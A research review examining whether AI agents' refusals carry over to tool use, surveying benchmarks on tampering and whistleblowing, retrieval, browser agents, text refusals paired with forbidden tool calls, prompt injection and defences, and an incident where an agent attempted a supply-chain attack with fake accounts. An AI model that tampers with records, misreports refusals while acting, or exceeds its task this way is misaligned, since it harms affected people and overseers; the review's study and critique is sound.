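Safety training can also make an agent do things its operator didn't ask for. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested agents that were told to summarise and log a company's internal documents. In 64 of the 128 scenarios, the documents revealed serious misconduct, such as improperly recognising revenue and then deleting the records. The other 64 looked similar but contained nothing wrong. The agents had a logging tool and could also send email and export, change or delete files.

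The benchmark counts a run as misaligned if the agent uses one of those file tools or emails an outsider such as a regulator or journalist. It also counts such emails separately as external contact, or whistleblowing. The team ran each scenario five times with each of 12 models, including four aligned models and four versions the team describes as abliterated.

The table gives the rates for each pair, with the aligned version first. The last column is calculated from the published overall rates, which is possible because each kind of scenario makes up half of the runs.

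| Model | External contact, wrongdoing | Misaligned, wrongdoing | Misaligned, harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.4% → 6.9% | 57.8% → 30.9% | 29.0% → 26.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.5% → 0.3% | 84.1% → 65.3% | 11.3% → 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% → 18.4% | 61.6% → 86.3% | 28.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.2% → 5.0% | 52.5% → 64.1% | 42.1% → 16.9% |

When the documents showed wrongdoing, removing refusals reduced whistleblowing by 84% in Gemma and 99% in Mistral. It increased misaligned actions overall by 40% in Llama and 22% in Qwen. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that whistleblowing comes largely from safety training in some model families, while other misaligned actions have mixed origins.

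The conclusion about whistleblowing is weaker than it looks, because two of the four altered models are not edited versions of the aligned ones. The altered Mistral is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, which OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, describes as a fine-tuned variant of Mistral's instruction-tuned release. That further training may have taught the model many things besides not refusing, and any of them could have contributed to the 99% drop. The altered Llama is also a Dolphin. The closest match to its name is dphn's *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, whose model card lists the pretrained Llama as its starting point. If that is the model the team used, the Llama row compares two different post-training recipes, and neither model had its refusals removed. Only the Gemma and Qwen comparisons test the edit itself. Whistleblowing fell from 43.4% to 6.9% in Gemma and from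 7.2% to 5.0% in Qwen.

The published rates don't show whether tampering became more or less common in Gemma and Mistral. Keluskar and colleagues describe the drops in these two models as reductions in leaking and tampering, but the misalignment rate also includes whistleblowing. Subtracting the external contact rate from the misalignment rate leaves the runs in which the agent misused a file tool and contacted no outsider. In the wrongdoing scenarios, the share of these runs rose in all four pairs: from 14.4% to 24.0% in Gemma, 56.6% to 65.0% in Mistral, 44.1% to 67.9% in Llama and 45.3% to 59.1% in Qwen. Some of these may be runs in which the agent would otherwise have sent an email as well as tampering.

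The edit made Qwen take misaligned actions more often when documents showed wrongdoing and much less often when they didn't, so its rate across all scenarios fell from 47.3% to 40.5%. Its completion rate for the assigned logging task also fell, from 97.3% to 74.8%, which suggests that the edit damaged more than refusals. The paper's introduction gives 68.3% as the misalignment rate of "Llama-8B" without saying which version, but the results table lists that rate for the altered version and 45.2% for the aligned one.

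It is debatable whether an agent that emailed a regulator had disobeyed anyone. Keluskar and colleagues say that the system prompt limits the agent to logging, but in the actual prompt, the assistant is a "general auditing tool" that can decide when and how to use its tools. The demand for secrecy appears only in the documents. Training also seems to matter more here than whether a model's refusals have been removed. Across all scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, an aligned model, took misaligned actions in 0.3% of runs, far less often than any of the altered models.

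No one was attacking these agents either. The benchmark somewhat resembles indirect prompt injection, because in both cases text that the agent reads leads it to act outside its task, but the benchmark's documents contain no instructions to the agent. An attacker could try forging evidence of a scandal to get an agent to send confidential material to an outside address. Based on these figures, the aligned Gemma might be easier to fool this way than the edited one, but nobody has reported trying such an attack.

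### Aligned agents with retrieval and uncensored models without it

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) claims that aligned models with access to Wikipedia or the web often behave less safely than uncensored models without that access. If so, connecting a model to a search tool could reduce its safety as much as removing its refusals.

The study covered four small open models, each in an aligned and an uncensored version, and used the aligned versions to build three agents: one that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the web. The questions about social bias came from BBQ and AIR-Bench, and the harmful requests came from XSTest and SafeArena, all of which are public collections. Another language model scored the answers. Each table cell gives the refusal rate of the uncensored model without retrieval, followed by the range for the three aligned agents.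 The range excludes agent variants with an added safety prompt.

| Model | BBQ (bias) | AIR-Bench (bias) | XSTest (harm) | SafeArena (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13%; 58–79% | 16%; 43–58% | 6%; 55–82% | 10%; 62–72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74%; 45–50% | 47%; 39–43% | 79%; 86–88% | 58%; 61–65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75%; 46–53% | 37%; 58–71% | 75%; 78–83% | 24%; 57–63% |
| Mistral 7B | 93%; 78–84% | 47%; 42–51% | 47%; 78–81% | 46%; 47–57% |

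On bias questions, some agents refused less often than the uncensored versions. All the Llama, Gemma and Mistral agents did so on BBQ. On AIR-Bench, the Llama agents and two of the three Mistral agents did, mostly by margins within the error bars. No Qwen agent did on either benchmark. On the two collections of harmful requests, no agent refused less often than the uncensored version in any of the 24 comparisons, though one Mistral agent came within a percentage point.

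Yu and colleagues also rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 (most harmful) to 5. These ratings also favored the aligned agents, which scored as safer than the uncensored models in 22 of the 24 comparisons on harmful requests. The exceptions were Mistral's two web agents on SafeArena, which scored 3.25 and 3.32 against the uncensored model's 3.34. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

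The best evidence for the claim on harmful requests is in an appendix. There the team gave the aligned Llama a different kind of retrieval, which finds Wikipedia passages by similarity of meaning. This agent refused 68% of the XSTest prompts and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, while the uncensored Llama refused 78% and 54%. Refusing less often did not always mean giving more harmful answers, since the aligned agent's answers scored as slightly safer on XSTest (4.59 against 4.41) and almost the same on SafeArena (3.54 against 3.61).

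The bias results are also less alarming than they sound. Yu and colleagues shortened the BBQ questions to suit a search engine, so an agent might be asked whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. An agent that looks up employment figures and reports them has not refused, and it may score worse for repeating a stereotype. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is asked whether men or women are more often victims of domestic violence. The team describes its answer as statistically supported, but uses it to illustrate how web access can introduce bias.

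Another problem is that some of the "uncensored" models had lost very few of their refusals. On BBQ, the uncensored Mistral refused 93% of the questions and its aligned original refused 95%. For Llama, the figures were 74% and 80%. An aligned agent that loses only a few refusals will therefore refuse less often than such a model. The removal was thorough in Qwen, whose refusals on BBQ fell from 90% to 13%, and its aligned agents still refused far more often than the uncensored version on every collection. The claim is thus best supported for the models that lost the fewest refusals, and this support reflects the quality of the altered models more than the value of alignment.

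The design also leaves out the comparison that matters most for agents. A full test would cross two factors, alignment and retrieval, and so would need four conditions. Yu and colleagues never gave an uncensored model retrieval. Gemma's refusal rates on SafeArena show what is missing:

| Gemma 3 4B | No retrieval | Wikipedia retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 88% | 63% |
| Uncensored | 24% | Not tested |

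Retrieval made the aligned model refuse less (top row). Without retrieval, the aligned model's refusal rate was 64 percentage points higher than the uncensored model's (left column). Neither comparison measures how much alignment helps once the model is an agent, because that requires a result for the uncensored model with retrieval, which is the empty cell.

If the uncensored Gemma still scored 24% with retrieval, alignment would add 39 points in the agent, and retrieval would have removed a good part of alignment's benefit. If retrieval lowered the uncensored model's score to close to zero, alignment would add about 63 points, almost as much as without retrieval. The published results are consistent with both possibilities. Measuring the missing score would require no new training, since the uncensored models and the retrieval software already exist.

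## Whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls

Retrieval made the aligned Gemma model refuse less often, and other tools may have the same effect. A model that declines to write a blackmail message in conversation might still write and send one when it controls an email account. Some researchers give the same aligned model similar requests with and without tools. Others compare what a model writes with the tool calls it makes in the same run. Refusals weakened in most of these tests, but the drop ranged from about 2 to more than 60 percentage points, partly because the studies count very different things as failures.

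### Browser agents in 2024

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserART, an early test with 100 harmful behaviours, each in a chat version and a browser version. The chat version might ask for a blackmail message, while the browser version asks the agent to write one and send it to a given address. In 47 behaviours the harm is in the content, and in the other 53 it is in what the agent does on a website, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. Most of the websites were imitations, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer or action was harmful.

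| Model | Harmful in chat | Harmful in chat, after a long web page | Harmful as browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 8% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 7% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| o1-mini | 5% | 1% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Every model was harmful more often as an agent, though for half of them the harmful share stayed below 23%. One possible reason is that an agent reads long web pages along with the user's request. To test this, the team put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request. The middle column shows that harmful answers became more common only in Gemini. In slides for a later version of the paper, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, the team says that giving the chat models tools also made little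 difference, but the slides contain no figures for this. Neither long context nor tools alone seems to cause the failure. The remaining possible causes are the agent's standing instructions, the loop of repeated actions and the rewording of the requests.

The agent loop probably matters because it gives the model repeated chances to comply. In several logs, the agent refused and then acted anyway. One agent, running on o1-mini, was asked to register a TikTok account with false details. It wrote three times that it couldn't help, then said it would fill in a fake name. A refusal evidently didn't end the run, so the model had to refuse again at every step, whereas a chat model faces the request only once. If an agent had a 10% chance of complying at each of ten independent steps, its chance of complying at least once would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Part of the gap in the table may therefore come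 from repeating the request, even if the model is just as likely to refuse at any one step.

In the best-known BrowserART results, the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours and the o1-preview agent 63, after team members reworded the requests each agent had refused. Kumar and colleagues report no chat results for the reworded requests, so these figures show how easily a person could manipulate the agents, not how much refusal is lost between chat and tool use. The rises from 12% to 74% and from 4% to 13% are the relevant measures of that loss.

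### Refusing in words while making the call

Newer models also refuse requests while still acting on them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) introduced a benchmark to count how often this happens. In February 2026, they tested six models, each acting as an assistant in one of six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. The assistant had four or five simulated tools, which returned invented personal records.

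Each field has seven harmful scenarios. Two ask the model to adopt a persona, three adapt attempts at data extraction from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and two simply ask for the forbidden data. Half of the requests name the tool to use and half describe only the goal. Every scenario ran under three system prompts:

- The neutral prompt tells the model to use its tools to help with the user's request.
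- The safety prompt adds that it must check that an action is authorised before calling any tool, and explain why if it can't comply.
- The tool-encouraging prompt adds that it should always call the relevant tools first, and call them proactively.

The experiment included repeated runs, with an external rule enforcer turned off, set to monitor or set to block. It produced 13,533 usable runs of harmful scenarios. Another 3,887 runs used legitimate requests.

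The benchmark scores the model's tool calls and its final reply separately. It checks every tool call against fixed rules and flags the forbidden ones. In most fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data is forbidden. In pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, it also depends on what the model requested, so a query for patient records is flagged but one for a summary of side effects isn't. The final reply counts as a refusal if it contains a recognised refusal phrase and none of the planted personal data. A run counts towards the GAP rate if the reply is a refusal but the model made at least one forbidden call. In one such run, the model cited data protection rules while it queried and exported clinical data.

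The table gives rates under the neutral, safety and tool-encouraging prompts, in that order.

| Model | No forbidden call | Refusal in text with a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80%, 95%, 74% | 2%, 1%, 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31%, 73%, 16% | 21%, 7%, 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33%, 57%, 24% | 4%, 5%, 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21%, 38%, 50% | 4%, 7%, 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30%, 64%, 25% | 8%, 6%, 9% |
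| GLM-4.7 | 23%, 60%, 15% | 7%, 4%, 8% |

GPT-5.2 refused in text while making a forbidden call in 21% of runs with the neutral prompt and 28% with the tool-encouraging prompt. No other model reached 10%, but a model can have a low rate simply because it rarely refused in text. Among runs with a text refusal under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of 266 (79%), compared with 53% for GLM and 7% for Claude. Someone monitoring GPT-5.2's replies for refusals would have missed most of the forbidden calls in those runs.

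The paper's subtitle says that text safety doesn't transfer to tool calls, but every run includes tools, so the results can't show whether a model would have refused the same request in chat. The benchmark also scores the reply that comes after all the tool calls, when the model has already seen the records. A model that queries a database, notices what it contains and declines to pass it on gets the same score as one that refuses and extracts the data anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the query is itself the violation. They add that exploration is an unlikely explanation when a run has only one forbidden call, as in 167 of the 219 cases under the safety prompt. That argument is weak, because cautious exploration would produce a single forbidden call followed by a refusal.

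The models attempted forbidden calls about as often when the rule enforcer was on and blocking them as when it was off, although the sample was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 10 to 13 percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, the enforcer reduced the share of runs in which personal data reached the final reply, by between 6 and 31 percentage points.

### Why conditioning on tool use shrinks the differences

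Claude looks much safer than the other models, with no forbidden call in 80% of neutral runs against 21% to 33%. Most of this lead disappears among runs with at least one tool call. Claude called no tools in 74% of neutral runs, while DeepSeek called none in 7%. A run without any calls can't contain a forbidden one, so

share with no forbidden call = *z* + (1 − *z*) × *s*

where *z* is the share of runs with no tool call and *s* is the share of tool-using runs in which every call was permitted. For Claude, 0.80 = 0.74 + 0.26 × *s*, which makes *s* about 23%. For DeepSeek, 0.21 = 0.07 + 0.93 × *s*, which makes it about 15%. Across all six models, *s* lies between 11% and 24%.

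Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance. But not calling any tools on a harmful request may itself be a refusal, and excluding runs without tool calls removes those refusals along with any general reluctance to use tools. The narrow range in the remaining runs shows that models that made any call usually made a forbidden one, not that the six models are equally safe.

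We can't tell whether Claude is cautious about forbidden calls or reluctant to use tools at all without knowing how often it calls tools on legitimate requests. It had no false alarms in 648 legitimate runs, but a model that never used tools would have the same record. DeepSeek's results show that avoiding forbidden calls can have little to do with safety. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because it stopped calling tools in 35% of runs, which nobody has explained.

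### A bank assistant with a transfer limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared the same models with and without tools under the same policy. They told Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a payment to avoid the limit. The requests were ordinary instructions, some made harder by ambiguous wording, arithmetic, claims of authority or an emergency.

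Each model received 50 requests of each type in three settings: without tools, with tools that carried out forbidden transfers, and with tools that blocked them. This gives 1,500 runs from 250 different requests. The study measured whether the model's reply gave advice that broke the policy when it had no tools, and whether it tried to make a forbidden transfer when it had them.

| Request type | Llama, without tools | Llama, with tools | Mistral, without tools | Mistral, with tools |
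|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the results show that Mistral broke the policy on emergency requests as often without tools as with them.

The larger problem is that the model could not break the transfer limit without tools. In that setting, the reply "I cannot transfer $2,000" is an accurate description of the model's abilities as well as compliance with the policy. The rise from 0% to 85% therefore compares two different kinds of violation and overstates the tool's effect. A fairer control would ask the model to write out the transfer it would make, and check that against the limit. Even without the comparison, the results with tools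 are bad, since Llama tried to break a clearly stated rule in 63% of plain requests, with no malicious user involved.

Some details of the paper are also hard to reconcile. The models ran with randomness turned off, and the two tool settings should look identical until the first transfer. Yet in the paper's example, the agent starts by sending $1,000 twice in one setting and by trying to send $2,000 at once in the other. Yu, Carroll and Bentley also report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of arithmetic runs but completed one in only 41%, and they conclude that blocking hides many attempts. The second figure is exactly half the first, which would happen if they divided completed violations by all 100 runs, though only 50 allowed a forbidden transfer to go through.

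### Harmful questions with image tools

The best-controlled comparison, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models that answer questions about images. Each model received the same 7,937 harmful image-request pairs twice, once without tools and once with tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. A typical pair is a picture of someone picking a pocket and a question about how to do it. GPT-5.2 judged whether the model had refused or warned the user, and agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled answers.

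The rate at which models failed to refuse was higher with tools in all 33 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, it rose by 5.7 percentage points, from 32.3% to 38.0%. The smallest rise was 2.3 points, for GPT-5.4, and the largest was 12.6, for GLM-5V-Turbo. These effects are far smaller than BrowserART's, but they are unlikely to be due to chance because the sample is large and the same requests were tested with and without tools.

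On one of the three benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 228 requests with tools that it refused without them, and refused 96 that it answered without them. The drop in safety is the difference, 132 requests, though some of the individual changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original image, the failure rate barely changed (34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake). The tool's output therefore seems to matter less than the use of the tool. The team also tested longer and shorter system prompts on five commercial models, and tools raised the failure rate by about 4 points with either. However, even the short prompt contains "Use tools to answer" in the tool condition and "Answer questions about images" in the condition without tools. The experiment rules out the length and structure of the prompt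 as the cause, but not the instruction to use tools.

They suggest that tool results push the original request into the background. Failures were more common in runs with more tool calls, but this is partly because a model that refuses at once makes no calls. In a better test, the software discarded the final answer of a model that had used tools, showed it the original image and question again, and asked for a new answer. This lowered the failure rate by 7.6%. Some of that drop may come from giving the model a second chance to refuse, since the experiment has no control that asks again without repeating the question.

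The study measures whether a model still refuses to write a harmful answer after using harmless tools, not whether it refuses to take an action such as sending an email or moving money.

### Why pages that warn against harm can increase it

Image tools mostly show a model what it has already seen, but a web search brings in new text. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues studied retrieval without separating the effect of that text from the effect of using a tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated the two in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, using a method called AgentREVEAL. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page from 1 (argues against the behaviour) to 5 (directly helps carry it out). Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then answered the requests under several conditions. GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full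 compliance).

| Condition | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Relevant page pasted into the prompt, no tool | 2.47 |
| Agent fetches the page first, then receives the harmful request | 2.44 |
| Agent fetches the page as part of the harmful request | 2.66 |
| As above, only pages that argue against the behaviour | 2.25 |
| As above, only off-topic pages | 1.72 |

Pages that argued against the behaviour, including safety warnings, still raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five. For example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when given only the request, but wrote a detailed template for one after fetching a fire warden's page about evacuating a building and reporting incidents.

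Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page makes the subject more prominent, and the model then supplies harmful details from its own training. The bomb threat fits this explanation, since the page contained nothing like it. Harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, and masking the page's subject-specific words made the models refuse again.

The result for off-topic pages also supports this explanation, but it could have another cause. The model is prompted to carry out the request "based on the content", and an off-topic page has no content relevant to the request. Some of the low scores may therefore come from models replying that the page didn't help.

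Using a tool accounts for only a small part of the effect. Pasting the page into the prompt raised the score by 0.67, and having the agent fetch it added another 0.19. Fetching the page for an innocent first message, before the harmful request arrived, lowered the score by 0.22 compared with fetching it for the harmful request itself. Adding an unrelated innocent message at the start lowered it by only about a third as much. Nawal and colleagues call this timing effect commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already begun to act on.

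Cautionary pages generally had a weaker effect on commercial models than on open ones. The score rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused most of these requests outright. It rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3. The scores of the two Gemini Flash models rose by 0.39 and 0.61, similar to the increases for the open models.

### The decision to call a tool

A later study, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), tested whether models would fetch a page to help with a harmful request. It gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page and a tool to fetch it. The models called the tool on between 8% (Mistral 7B) and 90% (Mistral Nemo 12B) of the requests. When the user asked only for a summary of the same page, the models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time, so they were able to use it but did not do so for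 some harmful requests.

When a model called the tool, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. Mistral 7B rarely called the tool, but it still answered harmfully from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call. Counting only tool calls would make it look like the safest of the seven models, although two of the Llama models and Granite gave harmful answers less often overall.

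To find out what triggers the restraint, the team split 147 of the requests into a topic, an operation and a degree of detail. In a request to explain step by step how to produce a controlled substance, the topic is the substance and the operation is explaining how to produce it. Replacing the operation with a neutral one changed the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The models seem to respond more to what the user wants done than to a dangerous subject. But the neutral versions, which GPT-4o wrote, also changed the wording and naturalness of the requests. The effect ranged from a 40-point change in the expected direction to a 6-point change in the opposite one.

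A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful calls. This strengthens the GAP result because the refusal came in the same turn as the call, so it is harder to explain as a reaction to the data. But fetching a public web page does no harm in itself, which makes this evidence weaker.

The study also includes the most direct test of whether text refusals can carry over to tool calls. The team trained each model further on 80 harmful requests answered with plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. No tool calls appeared in the training data, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. The rate of harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still made at least 94.9% of legitimate calls.

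Results for the other four models were inconclusive. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but called the tool on only 81% of legitimate requests. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling it on legitimate requests, and Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once and used the same settings for all of them, so unsuitable settings may have caused the failures. The three successes still show that refusals learned purely as text can carry over to tool calls.

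### An agent that attacked a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, on a security exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case as an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

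Nobody had asked for any of this, so the incident was rule-breaking during a legitimate task, not compliance with a harmful request. It is relevant to refusals because investigators could compare the model's judgement with its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

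The model may have thought its targets were fictional, but it also stated that attacking would harm real people, which makes an honest mistake less likely to be the full explanation. Shortly after the incident, AISI was unsure to what extent the agent believed it was in a test. In the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were part of the exercise, but Järviniemi and colleagues judged its justifications invalid.

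Alternatively, a direct question may make the model consider the harm, while the exercise directs it towards the hidden data. The model could then give the right answer when asked but never consider the harm while working. Chat evaluations have the same weakness, because the model is usually given only the harmful request.

### Weighing the explanations

Each study here tested the same trained model in chat and with tools, so further training for tool use can't explain the differences, although it can erode a model's refusals. The remaining explanations are how well the original training generalises and what the agent reads.

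Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training uses short conversations and seldom covers tasks like operating a browser. Olmo 3's training data fit this description, because the simulated tool-use examples don't teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models write text and choose tools through partly separate processes, and that safety training is aimed mainly at writing text.

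The evidence supports at most a partial separation between refusals in chat and refusals of tool calls. Adding three sentences about safety to GPT-5.2's system prompt raised the share of its runs with no forbidden tool call from 31% to 73%, so safety instructions do affect its choice of tools. Text-only refusal training had a similar effect in three open models. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on chat refusals and on tool refusals, so the role of the training data can only be inferred from the models' behaviour.

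There is stronger experimental evidence for the effect of system prompts that push for action, because the GAP benchmark changed only the text added to the prompt. For GPT-5.2, encouraging tool use lowered the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 16%. The benchmark's neutral prompt also tells the model to use its tools to help the user, so even the baseline includes some pressure to act. The same is true of both tool prompts in the image study. It is less clear what a model does when tools are available but nothing urges it to use them. The BrowserART slides describe such a test and suggest that little changes, but give no figures.

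Retrieved text explains failures later in a run, but not a model's first harmful call, which it makes before retrieving anything. In AgentREVEAL, relevant text caused most of the increase in harm even without a tool, so a chatbot with a pasted article has much of the same weakness as an agent. A safeguard that makes a model more cautious about its first call could therefore still leave it likely to comply once it retrieves a relevant page. Retrieved text also doesn't explain the image study, where a fake tool that added no new information did as much damage as a real one.

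## Injected instructions and misleading tool descriptions

Most of the tests so far involved a harmful request, which a model can in principle recognise from its content. But planted instructions can look harmless, so to resist them a model has to judge who wrote them and what the user has authorised.

### Judging who is speaking

In a chat, the harm lies in the text the model writes, so refusing to write it prevents the harm. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that an agent's actions are different, because the same tool call to delete an account is correct if the account's owner asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page. They define a good action as one that accomplishes what the user intended, uses no more authority than the user granted, and doesn't carry out an attacker's instruction. A score that records only refusals and compliance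 misses an agent that uses access to a whole account to finish the right task when it needed only one folder.

A model's input contains much of the information about where an instruction came from and how much authority the user granted, although its output does not. Agent software usually marks which text came from the user and which from a tool, and the user's request gives at least a rough idea of what is allowed. Li and Zhao therefore go too far when they conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe because the model never sees this information. Whether training can do so depends on whether models use these clues.

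Models may use the role markers less than developers intend. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in five sets of markers in turn, so that the same words appeared as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own reasoning, its reply and a tool's output. They then trained a probe to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only from differences the markers caused.

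In conversations, however, the probe responded mainly to style. If text sounded like a user's message but carried the markers of a tool's output, the probe still classed it as the user's and gave the correct label a probability of about 20% at most. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least of this confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

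The link with attack success is a correlation, and text that sounds like a user may also succeed because it is clearer or more persuasive. The probe results show that style and markers affect the model's internal state in similar ways. They don't show that the model has lost the information in the markers, which it might retain in a form the probe doesn't measure.

Models respond to what the user has authorised, but not reliably. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tests this with 4,200 pairs of ordinary work emails, written so that the two emails in each pair differ by one clause. For example, one email claims company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. The user either allows the assistant to reply or asks only for a summary.

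Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied more than 97% of the time when the user had allowed it. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. The false claim therefore had a much smaller effect than the user's wishes. Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, barely distinguished the paired emails (AUROC 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance), since neither email contains typical attack wording.

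These failures are mild because an unwanted acknowledgement does little damage. Some replies were also arguably acceptable, since the system prompt let the assistant act on requests that matched verifiable company policy, and some emails cited such a policy.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop all attacks of this kind. Suppose someone emails the agent to request a travel refund, claiming that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act only if the claim is true, but the email reads the same either way, so a fixed rule must either block genuine approvals or accept false ones. The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. An agent that could look up the approval in the company's records would avoid this dilemma, which refusal training alone can't resolve.

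### Resistance without refusal

If refusal is the wrong response to these attacks, models that resist them should rarely refuse, and *INFUSE* supports this. It tested command-line agents on 40 long tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, with instructions planted in files, settings and program output. Without added defences, an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended with the agent compromised, and no model refused in more than 1.0% of its runs.

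The remaining 80% or so include runs in which the agent read the planted text and ignored it, but also runs that failed or stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest compromise rate, 3.2%, because a spending cap cut many of its runs short, and the team warns against interpreting the figure as robustness. These rates come from a language-model judge, whereas automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as stolen files, found a compromise in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs. The judge also tended to miss compromises that human reviewers noticed, so the overall average may be too low.

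A user who checks only whether the task was finished can miss a successful attack. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs but completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out along with the requested work.

A test of defences on 20 of the attacks suggests that information about a text's source helps more than screening its content. The team chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence.

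| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Classifiers designed to screen chats for harm | about 44% |
| Labels stating where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Explicit instructions not to follow injected text | 14.3% |

None of these defences changed the model's training, so the agents could already use information about the source much better when the prompt drew attention to it. This is evidence against Li and Zhao's claim that the information is missing. The comparison is not exact, because the prompt-based defences covered fewer tasks for four of the five models. Explicit instructions also lowered some models' scores on the user's tasks, by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B.

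The agent software matters too. The team repeated 456 previously successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a repeat in the original software too, because an agent doesn't behave identically every time.

### Freezing the moment of attack

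In a full run, an agent may escape an attack only because it never reaches the planted text. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, avoided this problem by testing one step at a time. Because the agent software sends the model the whole text again at every step, a researcher can stop an agent at a chosen moment, save the text the model is about to read, and give that text to any other model. The team calls the result a threat snapshot. It fixes:

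- the full text the model would read, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool descriptions
- the place where the attacker's text goes
- the attacker's goal, and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1

In one of the paper's examples, a coding assistant has read a rules file that an attacker altered and is about to write code. The score depends on whether the assistant adds the attacker's software package to the code.

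The b3 benchmark contains ten agents, each at three levels of protection, for a total of 30 snapshots. The first level has light security instructions. The second has stricter instructions and usually more surrounding text. The third combines the light instructions with a check by the same model.

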